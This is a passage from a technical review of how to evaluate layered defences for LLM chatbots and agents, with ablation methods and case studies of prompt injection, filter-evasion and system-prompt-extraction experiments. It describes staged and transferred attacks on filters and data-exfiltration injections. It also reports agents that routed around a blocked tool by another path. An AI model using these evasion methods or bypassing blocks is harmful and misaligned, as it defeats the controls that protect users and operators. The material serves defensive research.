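Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, but an attacker searches for inputs on which every layer fails. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Example Defenses* how effective this search can be against image classifiers. They combined three detectors of altered images, designed by different teams, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Without the detectors, an attacker had to change an image by an average of 0.11, on a standard measure of distortion, to make the classifier mislabel it. With all three, the average rose to 0.18, still too small a change for a person to notice.

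Components designed to complement each other did little better. One defence compared the classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. On handwritten digits, beating the combination took 23% more distortion than beating the colour reduction alone, but on photographs it took less.

The researchers also tried attacks built for one detector on the other two. Success rates ranged from 18% to 96%, depending on the pair. Attacks built for one of the detectors fooled the others only 18% and 21% of the time. An evaluator who ran only those attacks would have thought that the detectors covered each other's weaknesses well, yet an attack designed for all three beat them together. Testing whether layers share weaknesses therefore requires attacks on the complete stack as well as attacks built for single layers.

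*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful about weak defences. It reports that it is hard to pick two or three image transformations that work against every kind of attacker, but suggests that a larger and more varied collection can fill the gaps. This is compatible with the 2017 results, which came from small collections, but a larger collection is not necessarily more varied.

### The STACK experiment

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, June 2025, revised February 2026) tested a layered defence for a chatbot. One filter read the user's request before it reached the open model Qwen3-14B, and another read the model's answer. Both filters used the general-purpose model Gemma 2 with written instructions and examples. The output filter did not receive the request, because a text that fooled the input filter might otherwise have fooled both.

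The test conditions favoured the defence. The filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which would be unacceptable in most products. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a dataset that avoids questions with an innocent use. The attacker could try 40 rephrasings of each request, but an attack counted as successful only if an automatic judge gave the answer the highest possible harm score.

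| Attack on the defended chatbot | ASR |
|---|---|
| Existing attack that rewords requests persuasively | 0% |
| Staged attack, with knowledge of which component refused | 71% |
| Staged attack developed on a stand-in and then transferred | 33% |

The staged attack finds a way past each component separately and then combines the results. The 71% comes from the best of four final combinations. The others did less well because parts that work separately can interfere with each other. Even the best combination did worse than the existing attack did on the model without filters, so the filters still gave some protection.

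For the transferred attack, the researchers built a stand-in for the target, with filters that used a different model and simpler instructions. Developing the attack took 15 hours on an H100 AI chip, compared with 507 hours for the staged attack on the real system. It also needed only 40 queries to the target per request, which would be harder for a monitoring team to spot. But the 33% figure slightly overstates what a complete outsider could do, because the researchers chose their best candidates by testing them on the target's individual filters.

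STACK tested a chat pipeline with no tools, gate or sandbox, and the user was the attacker. McKenzie and colleagues expect the results to be relevant to prompt injection, but their numbers can't be applied to the payments assistant. A fraudster who sends an invoice may never learn which layer stopped it, and no wording can add an account to the supplier list. The experiment does show that a stack can resist every attack in a fixed suite and still fail against one designed for its separate parts.

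### Depriving the attacker of information

To make staged attacks harder, McKenzie and colleagues recommend that all refusals look alike, whichever component issues them. A fast refusal can also reveal that an early filter blocked the request, so they suggest running every request through all the stages. When they wrote the paper, Claude Opus 4's API showed which component had blocked a request. According to the 2026 conference version of *STACK*, users could work this out indirectly for GPT-5, and attacks on individual components revealed weaknesses in both systems.

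Uniform refusals do not stop an attacker who develops an attack on a stand-in system and then transfers it. To counter such attacks, the researchers advise companies to restrict access to their filters and to any closely related models, and to build the filters from private data or unreleased models. A filter that reads the answer as the model writes it would also have stopped their transferred attack, although it could let the beginning of a harmful answer through.

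All of this is worth doing, but a company shouldn't count on the information staying secret. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that an evaluator should also test what happens when the attacker has it.

### Later tests of complete stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with fairly weak safety training, and ran an attacker that knew the defences. They warn that "failing together" can mean three things. Two layers may be vulnerable to the same harmful requests when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each layer. A single prompt may get past both layers. Or an attacker may beat the whole stack, which is what matters to a company using it. Measuring either of the first two does not reliably predict the third.

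Most of the protection came from one layer, a trained guard model that reads requests and answers. The ASR was 3% with the guard alone and 2% with all seven layers, a difference too small for the experiment to resolve. The researchers therefore removed the guard and attacked the other six layers together. The ASR was 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone. Based on separate tests of each layer, the expected ASR was 47.3%, so the extra layers helped less than half as much as expected.

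The researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and none had a lower ASR than its stronger layer alone. The full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, up from 8% for the model without defences. Adding layers can therefore greatly reduce benign success while improving security little.

Much of the overlap seems to arise because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence. Accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker layers, but only 34% on Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily. The cause of the overlap matters to a developer choosing what to fix, but it doesn't change the damage done when layers fail together.

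The results also depend on the attack. A different attack got past the guard in 19% of cases instead of 3%, with a thirtieth of the search budget. A stack that relies mainly on one strong layer can therefore look much safer under one attack than under another.

### When another layer adds security

Yang's experiment included a gate of 174 fixed rules that search a proposed action for particular text patterns. The gate missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, more than many of the language-model judges did. But the rules and a judge that missed 10.5% on its own both missed the same action only 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This was a quarter of the rate at which the two judges both missed the same action.

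The rules and the judge check the same actions but fail for different reasons: rules miss patterns nobody thought to list, and a judge can be wrong about what an action would do. Adding rules helps only if they catch something the rest of the stack misses. In one test, an extra set of rules cut the gate's own miss rate by at least a fifth but stopped none of the actions that had got past three judges.

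Low overlap also helps little if one layer misses too much. On a set of cases about cloud services and similar systems, which the rules did not cover well, the rule gate missed 52.9%. Even if its errors were independent of the judge's, the gate would let through about half of what the judge misses. Yang did not show that the two are independent, and the test had no adaptive attacker. An attacker who knows the rules could write a harmful action that avoids them and then try to get it past the judge.

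Layers are most likely to fail separately when they also check different information. The payments assistant's filter checks the wording of the invoice, while the gate compares the account number with the supplier list. To get past both, a fraudster needs convincing text and an account on the list, and improving the text doesn't help get the account listed. Adding the list check is therefore likely to stop more attacks than adding another filter.

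The company's procedures can still give the two layers a shared weakness. If a clerk adds new accounts to the list by copying them from invoices, one forged invoice can eventually defeat both the filter and the gate. Phoning the supplier on a known number before changing the list would remove this weakness. Evaluators can look for hidden shared weaknesses by removing one layer at a time, but they should also attack the process for adding accounts to the list.

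## Removing layers to find which one provides the security

Removing one layer at a time gives misleading results when two layers stop the same attacks. If either is removed, the other still stops them, so both look useless.

### Four designs applied to one stack

An evaluator can run an ablation by removing one layer at a time from the full stack, testing each layer alone, adding the layers one by one, or testing every combination.

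Suppose 100 attacks all succeed against an agent without defences. Layers A and B each stop the same 80 attacks, layer C stops 15 others, and 5 get past all three.

| Layers present | Attacks stopped | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| C | 15 | 85% |
| A, or B, or A and B | 80 | 20% |
| A and C, or B and C, or all three | 95 | 5% |

Removing only layer A or only layer B from the full stack leaves the attack success rate (ASR) at 5%, while removing only layer C raises it to 20%. An evaluator who stopped there would conclude that C provides all the security. If the company then dropped both A and B to save money, the ASR would rise to 85%.

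Tested alone, layers A and B each stop 80 of the 100 attacks, and the third layer stops 15. These figures add up to 175 because some attacks are stopped by more than one layer. They show that A and B are strong, but you can't tell from them that B adds no protection for a company that already has A.

When layers are added in sequence, the credit each one gets depends on the order. If A is added before B, A is credited with 80 and B with nothing, and the reverse is true if B is added first. *AttackEval* (2026) tests an email assistant's filters this way, starting with a keyword list, then adding checks for disguised or off-topic text, and then an analysis of the sender's intent. No configuration uses the intent analysis alone, so the results can't show whether the keyword list is still needed.

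Testing every combination provides enough data to average over all the orders. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. If v(S) is the number of attacks that a set of layers S stops, and there are n layers in all, the value for layer i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

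where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. Three layers have six possible orders. A comes before B in three of them and gains 80 each time, and it gains nothing in the other three, so its average is 40. B also gets 40 and C gets 15, which makes 95, the number of attacks the full stack stops.

| Design | A | B | C | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one layer | 0 | 0 | 15 | Whether to drop this layer and keep the rest |
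| One layer alone | 80 | 80 | 15 | Which layer to install first |
| Add A, then B, then C | 80 | 0 | 15 | Whether the next layer is worth adding |
| Average over all orders | 40 | 40 | 15 | How to share the credit for the 95 |

The Shapley value can be the same for two layers that work only together as for two that duplicate each other. Suppose A only tags suspicious text, and B only blocks payments that depend on tagged text. Neither stops any attacks alone, but together they stop 80. The Shapley value is again 40 each. An evaluator should therefore publish the results for all the combinations along with any average.

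Each added layer doubles the number of combinations, from 16 for the payments assistant's four layers to 1,024 for ten. If that is too many to test, a reasonable compromise is to test the full stack, every single removal and every pair of removals, which takes 56 configurations for ten layers. In the example, removing A and B together would have exposed the duplication.

### What "off" means

Some layers handle only part of the traffic. For example, a gate might approve clear cases and send doubtful payments to a slower check. If the evaluator removes the slower check, they must also decide what happens to the doubtful payments, and the result depends on that choice.

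Suppose 50 payments are doubtful, and the slower check would refuse 45 and approve five. If doubtful payments go through once the check is removed, the removal changes 45 decisions. If the gate refuses them instead, the removal changes only five. A check that always refused would have matched the real one in 45 of the 50 cases, so the real check's ability to distinguish between payments appears to contribute much less than the first result suggested.

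*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) finds this problem in a gateway that screens tool calls. Turning off one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how "off" was defined. The paper recommends replacing the stage with one that always gives the same answer, as well as removing it. In its sample of 19 layered defences, researchers measured contributions by removing or isolating components in 16, and did not report for any of the 19 what mix of attacks and harmless traffic reached the deleted stage.

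### Paired attacks and re-optimised attacks

In a paired test, the evaluator runs the same attacks with and without the layer and looks at the cases whose outcome changed. If the layer makes no difference, a change should be equally likely in either direction. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Suppose that attacks in 30 of the company's 200 test invoices succeed with the assistant's filter on, and 40 succeed with it off. If removing the filter turned ten failed attacks into successes and no successes into failures, the p-value is 0.002. If it turned 35 failures into successes and 25 successes into failures, the p-value is about 0.25. The two ASRs are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who reports only the rates leaves out the evidence needed to tell the cases apart. Running the unchanged stack twice is also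 worthwhile, because it shows how many outcomes change even when the defences stay the same.

Pairing requires fixed attacks, which can bias the comparison. If the attacker developed them against an undefended agent, a new layer will look stronger than it is. If the attacker developed them against the full stack, removing a layer may seem to change little, because nobody has searched for the openings this creates. The replays by Jain and colleagues showed that attacks can be very specific to their target.

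To measure what a layer is worth against an adaptive attacker, the evaluator has to let the attacker start again on each configuration with the same budget. The layer's marginal contribution is then

ASR*(stack without the layer) − ASR*(full stack),

where ASR* is the rate for the best attack found against that configuration. The texts will differ, but the evaluator can still pair the goals, for example by checking whether the attacker redirected the same invoice both times. A layer that only blocks things should never raise ASR*. If the rate does rise, the search was weak, chance intervened, or the layer also changes how the agent behaves.

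### Steps that change one thing and steps that change several

Jing added the layers of the Windows gate and sandbox one after another. The table shows what happened to the 117 disguised commands that could run. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | What changed from the row above | Commands that succeeded | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | | 115 | 98.3% |
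| Gate that checks command text | Several things | 51 | 43.6% |
| All policy layers | Several things | 36 | 30.8% |
| Adds a check that the approved file is unaltered | One thing | 36 | 30.8% |
| Adds the sandbox | One thing | 9 | 7.7% |

The policy layers reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.3% to 30.8%, but the steps involved changed several things at once, such as the kinds of request the system accepts, how it handles errors and how it keeps records. The results therefore support a claim only about the combined effect of these changes. Jing uses causal language only for the last two steps.

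The file check is meant to catch an agent that alters a file after approval. It stopped none of the disguised commands, but on 31 cases of tampering with approved actions it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. An evaluator who tested only disguised commands might have removed the check as useless.

The sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36 commands and let through none that the previous version had stopped. Reporting only the fall from 98.3% to 7.7% would have credited the policy layers with stopping those 27 commands. The sandbox also blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks, because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of places where the agent could write files. The policy layers blocked none. An ablation should identify which layers block ordinary tasks as well as which layers stop attacks.

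The last row of the table depends on a program that predicts what the sandbox would do, so Jing ran a separate removal test on the real sandbox. Of the 88 commands that could be tried with the sandbox both on and off, 45 changed from refused to executed when it was off, and none changed from executed to refused. If the sandbox had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about six times in 100 trillion. Turning off the sandbox also turned off a rule for handling approval requests, so the test didn't fully isolate the sandbox's effect, but that rule accounted for only four refusals when the sandbox was on.

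Removing a layer can make test attacks dangerous. On Jing's first attempt with the sandbox off, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file. Jing then repeated the test without six commands that could still reach the live system.

The sandbox's contribution is 51% in the removal test and 23 percentage points in the table. The figures differ partly because the sandbox came last in the sequence, so the table credits it only with stopping commands that the gate had missed. The removal test appears to have had no gate in front of the sandbox, since none of the refusals Jing lists came from one. In that test, 7.6% of the 66 commands that fairly tested the sandbox had an effect, almost the same as the 7.7% predicted for the gate and sandbox together. The samples differ, so this doesn't show that the gate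 is redundant, but Jing's results don't establish how much the gate adds once the sandbox is in place. Running the sandbox alone on all 117 commands would help to measure this.

The close match between 7.6% and 7.7% is also less reassuring than it looks. On the same 66 commands, the program predicted a success rate of 3.0%. Across all 94 commands that Jing sent to the real sandbox, it predicted five successes. Five commands did succeed, but none were the ones it had predicted. The program and the sandbox still agreed in 89.4% of cases, because nearly all the commands failed in both. A program that predicted failure every time would have agreed with the sandbox in 94.7% of cases.

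The mismatch arose partly because the program treated a sandbox that blocks writing to a file as also blocking its deletion, while the real sandbox allowed some deletions on other drives. The totals can therefore match even when the program is wrong about which attacks a layer stops, and a company needs to know which attacks those are to decide what else to install.

### Prompt layers and network layers

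*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested most of its defence layers individually. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and had a secret key in its context. It was asked to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to send the key to the attacker's server. In the main experiment, which used no defences, the agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks its final answer looked harmless.

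They then tried each defence 30 times on one version of the attack.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the server | Request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around outside content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
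| Block on words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Block on random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% |

In the row for the list of allowed domains, the agent tried to contact the server every time, and the list blocked every attempt. With the warning, two thirds of the attacks still succeeded, and the tags alone had no effect. For this attack and this model, a network layer clearly protected the key better than a prompt layer.

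The experiment can't rank the four network and content checks, because all of them scored zero in only 30 runs each. Two of the zeros are also hard to attribute to the checks themselves. The block on random-looking values inspects a request after the model has written it, so it shouldn't affect whether the model tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% to zero. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values when it is monitored, but as they describe the check, the model has no way of knowing about it. Some other difference between the runs seems a more likely cause. The word filter has the same problem to a lesser degree.

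The attack was also easy for these defences to catch. Its server was outside the allowed domains, and the list of suspicious words for web addresses included one that appears in the paper's sample attack. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could get around these checks, for instance by sending the data through a trusted site. They say the results show the marginal value of each defence, but testing each layer alone can't show what it adds to the others.

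### All eight combinations

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, tested every combination of three components. Their system, from Oracle, protects groups of agents that send each other messages. The local guard is a language model that inspects what each agent reads and does. The fixed rules check which agents may contact each other, in what format and with what abilities. The role check is a language model that judges whether a message suits the role the developer has given an agent. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent model, the overall ASRs across six benchmarks were:

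| Components on | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed rules | 26.4% |
| Role check | 21.7% |
| Fixed rules and role check | 22.0% |
| Local guard | 7.8% |
| Local guard and fixed rules | 7.7% |
| Local guard and role check | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

These eight rates are enough to work out each component's contribution under three of the designs, in percentage points of ASR.

| Component | Alone | Removed from the full stack | Shapley value |
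|---|---|---|---|
| Local guard | 19.3 | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| Role check | 5.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Fixed rules | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Here the designs rank the components in the same order, so a simple removal test would have been enough to find the most important one. The role check contributes about half as much in the full stack as it does alone, because another component also stops some of the same attacks.

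The overall ranking depends on the mix of attacks. More than a third of the cases come from one benchmark, OverThink, where the attacker only tries to make the agent do needless reasoning. The local guard cut the ASR there from 34.5% to zero. On ACIArena, whose attacks spread from one agent to another, the guard alone barely lowered the ASR, from 24.0% to 23.8%, while the role check alone halved it to 12.0%. If all six benchmarks counted equally, the guard alone would lower the ASR by about 13 points and the role check by about seven, a much smaller gap than between the overall figures of 19.3 and 5.4.

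The fixed rules provided almost no protection, although fixed rules provided most of the protection in Jing's tests and in *Silent Egress*. The difference probably comes from what the rules inspect. A malicious message can pass rules that check its route and format, but a stolen key has to go to an address that isn't on the list of permitted ones, so a rule that checks addresses can block it. All of these figures come from the benchmarks' own attacks, and an attacker who adapted to the local guard might reduce its lead.

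### When every version scores zero

In the *AttriGuard* ablation (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), most versions of the defence stopped every attack, which left little to compare on security. AttriGuard tests every tool call before it runs. It has the agent choose again with the outside text rewritten to remove anything that works as a command, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. Another language model decides whether two calls are similar enough to count as the same.

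The researchers changed one design choice at a time and tested each version with the same fixed attack on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Version | Benign success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.59% | 0.00% |
| Weaker rewriting | 76.47% | 12.17% |
| Stronger rewriting | 67.65% | 0.00% |
| Calls must match exactly | 64.71% | 0.00% |
| No instruction about scheduling calls | 67.65% | 0.43% |
| Agent works only from the rewritten text | 61.76% | 0.00% |

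The paper concludes that every core component is necessary. For security, the table supports this only for the strength of the rewriting, and the 0.43% attack success rate there appears to be one success in 230 attacks. No attacks succeeded against the other versions. The other components may still help the agent finish its work, but the benign percentages fit a set of only 34 tasks, so requiring an exact match meant that the agent completed two fewer.

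On 61 AgentDojo cases, an adaptive attack succeeded 6.56% of the time with Gemini 2.5 and 9.84% with Llama 3.3, far less often than against the other defences in the comparison. But the researchers ran it only on the complete system, and with the stronger rewriting instead of the standard setting, so nobody knows whether the versions that tied at zero would also tie under an adaptive attack.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in all, and let the attacker adapt to each configuration separately. The target was a chatbot with no tools and three secrets in its system prompt, and the attacker was the user. In each round, a language model wrote ten attacks, kept the five that scored best and used the chatbot's replies to write the next ten. An attack scored 0.30 for each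 secret it leaked, 0.10 for the chatbot's persona name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the prompt.

Five configurations had a single layer that worked on the chatbot's input or instructions. All five eventually reached a score of at least 0.9, which normally means all three secrets leaked.

| Single layer | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input filter | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
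| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking of instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the text | 277 |

An output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt leaked nothing in 500 rounds, either alone or with the other five layers. The researchers ran each version three times. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000, but the paper reports 15,000.

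For the ablation, the researchers removed the output filter from the full stack and repeated the attacks. This time, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, too low for even one complete secret. The output filter alone and the other five layers together were therefore each enough to prevent a complete secret from leaking, like layers A and B in the worked example. The paper's claim that only output filtering held is true of the layers tested individually, but it understates how well the other five worked in combination.

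That credit is still uncertain. In the configurations that broke, hundreds of attacks could achieve almost nothing before one extracted nearly everything, so the stack without the filter might have failed in round 600. The output filter's perfect score is also weaker evidence than 15,000 failed attacks would suggest, because the filter and the scoring program both search for exact text from the prompt. An altered version of a secret could pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues work mostly at Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing the paper recommends.

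### The same layer with another model or another attack

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant. Five agents, all using the same language model, run the plant. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. The simulation has ten policy layers that can be switched on or off, including a check on who sent a message and a lock on certain alarms. The tenth layer turns on the other nine together.

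The published results compare only all ten layers off with all ten on, so they can't show which layer matters. Even with all ten off, a program that classifies each action and a simulated human who approves the serious ones remain active. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in each of the four situations tested, each based on about 72 attack sessions.

| Situation | GPT-5.4 mini, off | GPT-5.4 mini, on | Claude Haiku 4.5, off | Claude Haiku 4.5, on |
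|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, with safety adviser | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Normal operation, no adviser | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, with safety adviser | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, no adviser | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |

On average, the layers lowered the ASR by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude often writes ordinary prose instead of the structured requests the layers are designed to check, so the layers aren't triggered. That could explain why a layer has no effect on Claude, but not why it would make Claude less safe.

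Chance is a simpler explanation for the rise. The largest increase for Claude is from 24 to 31 of 72 sessions, and a gap that size would appear about one time in four if the layers had no effect. The fall from 18.1% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4 mini is much harder to attribute to chance. The data therefore give some support to the claim that the layers helped GPT-5.4 mini more than Claude, but hardly any to the claim that they harmed Claude. Lee and colleagues also warn that their most striking result comes from a single situation and needs repeating.

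The comparison between the models isn't paired, because the attack program wrote new messages for each one. When the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded sessions to both, the order reversed, with attack success rates of 11.4% for GPT-5.4 mini and 8.7% for Claude. None of the replayed sessions came from normal operation with the layers and the adviser on, so the replay can't confirm the biggest difference in the table.

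The researchers switched only the safety adviser separately. In normal operation with the policy layers on, adding it cut GPT-5.4 mini's ASR from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. The adviser uses the same model as the team it advises, and in the logs the Claude version approved many forged orders that the GPT version rejected. An advisory layer can help an attack succeed, because its approval may persuade the other agents.

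Researchers who don't remove each layer separately can easily credit the wrong one. In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, an attack that tries to hide a pressure alarm has a low success rate, which they attribute to the alarm lock. But the low rates include the runs with the lock off, and an always-on part of the system also blocks attempts to silence forbidden alarms.

An even smaller change can also have uneven effects. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked both versions live, so the attacks could adapt to the new paragraph. Across six scenarios and three defending models, the attacker succeeded in 110 of 270 contests without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it.

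| Scenario | Without the paragraph (of 45) | With the paragraph (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Forged review scores for a rejected paper | 13 | 0 |
| Forged authority in a gaming assistant | 10 | 0 |
| Instructions hidden in an audit | 6 | 1 |
| Instructions hidden in meeting notes | 30 | 23 |
| Approval of unsafe code | 33 | 28 |
| Another user's password | 18 | 18 |

The paragraph stopped the attacks that depended on a forged later addition, but it had no effect on the password attacks, which don't need to contradict anything. The changes in the three other scenarios are small enough that they could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 31 of the 40 successful attacks that disappeared, and it was the only model on which the forged review scores or the gaming attack had worked. The paragraph would have looked nearly useless in a suite without those two scenarios, or in a test of only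 the other two models.

The reverse happens when an evaluator picks the case with the largest effect. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) examines a label that tells the model a message came from another agent. For the ablation, the researchers chose the combination of test case and model on which three agents had differed most. One agent had refused every time, while attacks on the other two had succeeded 90% and 95% of the time. This is a sensible way to find out whether the label can matter at all, but a company deciding whether to add it to its own assistant would need the average effect over cases not chosen for their results.

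## Telling the model's refusals from the guard's blocks

A removal test shows how much worse the defence gets without a layer, but not what stopped each attack while every layer was on. An attack on a defended agent can fail because a guard (a filter or gate outside the model) blocked it or because the model refused, and both count as the same failure in the ASR. A company whose assistant has an ASR of zero may have a good guard, or it may have a model that refuses nearly every attack and a guard that does little. In the second case, switching to a cheaper model that refuses less could let more attacks succeed.

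### Two questions with different answers

Good logs can show which layer stopped an attack, but finding out what would have happened without that layer requires a comparison with it switched off. People often confuse these two questions.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a filter blocked the same number of harmful requests to two models but prevented more harmful answers on one than on the other. The filter, WildGuard, screened requests to InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two open chat models that accept text and images. It blocked all 100 harmful plain-text requests sent to each model. Without the filter, 5 of the requests succeeded on InternVL3 and 45 on Pixtral.

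When more than one layer would stop an attack, the earliest one gets the credit. An input filter that runs before the model gets credit for attacks the model would have refused, and the model gets credit for attacks that a gate after it would have blocked. If the payments assistant ignores the hidden line in an invoice, the gate never receives a bad payment, so its log is empty even if it would have blocked one.

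Many of the requests a filter flags can be ones the model would refuse anyway. In one set of 647 requests in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the model refused 307 and answered 340. The filter Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. It therefore flagged roughly 80 requests that the model refused without its help, and 14 where it could have changed the outcome.

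### Counting blocks and refusals separately

The counting method that Zhang and colleagues used needs no extra runs. When their filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the request, so no response can be both a block and a refusal by the model. They counted blocks by searching for that exact sentence, and a language model judged which of the other responses were refusals. A looser search for similar sentences would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks. The filter's share of the refusals is

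blocks / (blocks + refusals by the model).

The researchers changed what the filter read but kept the filter, the models, the harmful requests and the judge the same. The filter's share was 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99%, depending on what it read.

The share was 0% when the attacker sent the request as a picture of text, with only a placeholder sentence in the text box. WildGuard reads only text, so it never received the pictures and blocked none of them. Every refusal came from the model. WildGuard also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as pictures. Another filter, which can read images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful pictures.

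This gap in coverage hardly affected the total number of refusals on InternVL3. With a text-only filter, the system refused 91 of the 100 pictures, but none of those refusals came from the filter. With the image-reading filter, it refused all 100, and 99 of those refusals came from the filter. On Pixtral, which refuses less, the ASR was 60% with no filter, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with the image-reading filter. A developer who tested only on InternVL3 could easily have chosen the less effective filter.

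The middle figures come from requests that the attacker disguised as code-completion exercises or formal logic problems. The filter checked these requests exactly as the attacker sent them.

| Model and disguise | ASR without filter | Blocks by filter | Refusals by model | Filter's share | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, code | 57% | 28 | 34 | 45% | 48% |
| InternVL3, logic | 39% | 30 | 44 | 41% | 25% |
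| Pixtral, code | 60% | 28 | 35 | 44% | 44% |
| Pixtral, logic | 51% | 30 | 43 | 41% | 31% |

The outcomes in a row can add up to more than 100 because separate judges score harm and refusal, and some responses refuse and then partly comply. The filter blocked 28 to 30 requests in each test but lowered the ASR by only 9 to 20 points, since many of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. The 9-point drop could be due to chance.

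The share rose to 99% when the filter read the original request instead of the disguised one. The filter blocked 98 of 100 requests, the model refused about one, and the attack success rate was 1%. An ordinary results table would present this test the same way as the other two.

Zhang and colleagues thought of this analysis only after collecting their first data, so they wrote down two predictions and tested them on 20 further sets of results, where both held. Their percentages don't apply to the payments assistant because they tested chat models without tools. The company can still use their counting method if it logs every call the model proposes as well as the ones that run.

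### Letting the filter read the answer

The 99% result depends on an error by the evaluator. Suppose the payments company tests its filter on invoices in which the attacker has disguised the hidden line. The test program also keeps a plain copy of each instruction, such as "pay this account instead". If the program sends the plain copy to the filter and the disguised invoice to the model, the filter's task is much easier than it will ever be in use, because a real attacker doesn't supply the plain copy.

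This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code of four other test systems and a popular benchmark, and found that the benchmark stores the plain request next to the attack text without marking which is which. They did not find anyone else's published result that the error had inflated, so the only confirmed case is their own.

ECSO is a defence that acts only when a request includes an image. It asks the model whether its first answer was harmful and, if so, has it write a new one from a description of the image. The researchers attached an irrelevant picture to each disguised request to trigger ECSO. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 63 points, from 68% to 5%, when the plain request was inserted into ECSO's prompts. It fell by only 3 points, which is well within chance, when the prompts contained the disguised text that the attacker had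 sent.

The two versions had run on different days. When the researchers repeated them together, the realistic drop was 11 points, still not statistically significant. The exact size of the correction is uncertain, but most of the original effect was an artefact. ECSO was more effective on GPT-4o mini, where it lowered the ASR by a realistic 28 points in the same repeat.

The researchers had wrongly predicted that the plain request helped ECSO recognise harmful answers. On InternVL3 and Pixtral, supplying it only to the step that judges the answer changed the ASR by at most 4 points. Supplying it only to the step that writes the replacement answer lowered the ASR by 18 and 26 points in the two tests where the full effect was largest. ECSO had replaced the attack with the plain request, so the final score measured how the model responds to that request rather than to the attack.

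A stronger attack would not have exposed this error, because the error did not come from the attack. It did not affect one defence in the study, SemanticSmooth, which rewrites the attacker's text in several ways and takes a majority vote over the answers. SemanticSmooth cut the ASR for code-disguised requests on InternVL3 from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever version its voting step read.

### Four outcomes instead of one rate

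*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* extends this kind of accounting to agents that act through tools. Its test bed uses a relay program, called a gateway, to copy everything that passes between the agent software and the model. The agent software cannot edit this copy, and the attacker cannot reach it. A second record holds the attacker's conversation with the agent. Actions that involve no call to the model leave only indirect traces in the gateway's copy.

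The attacker was another agent with permission to send tasks. It tried to get the target to install a program that would accept commands directly from the attacker. The test covered three versions of the attack, three agent programs and five models, with 20 runs of each combination.

| Class | What happened | What decided the outcome | Share of 900 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model carried out none of the harmful task | Model | 50.1% |
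| B | The model began the harmful task, then stopped by itself | Model | 13.8% |
| C | The model complied, but the agent software blocked it | Agent software | 9.1% |
| D | The attack succeeded | Nothing stopped it | 27.0% |

The 9.1% understates how well the agent software blocks attacks, because the software can block an action only when the model complies. The model complied in the 325 runs in classes C and D, and the software stopped 82 of them, or 25%. This figure also omits some blocks. When the software blocked an action, the model often tried another way to do the same thing, for example by writing a file through the terminal after the file tool had blocked it. If the second route worked, the run went into class D and the earlier block was not counted.

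The classes also explain differences between the agent programs that a single rate would leave unexplained.

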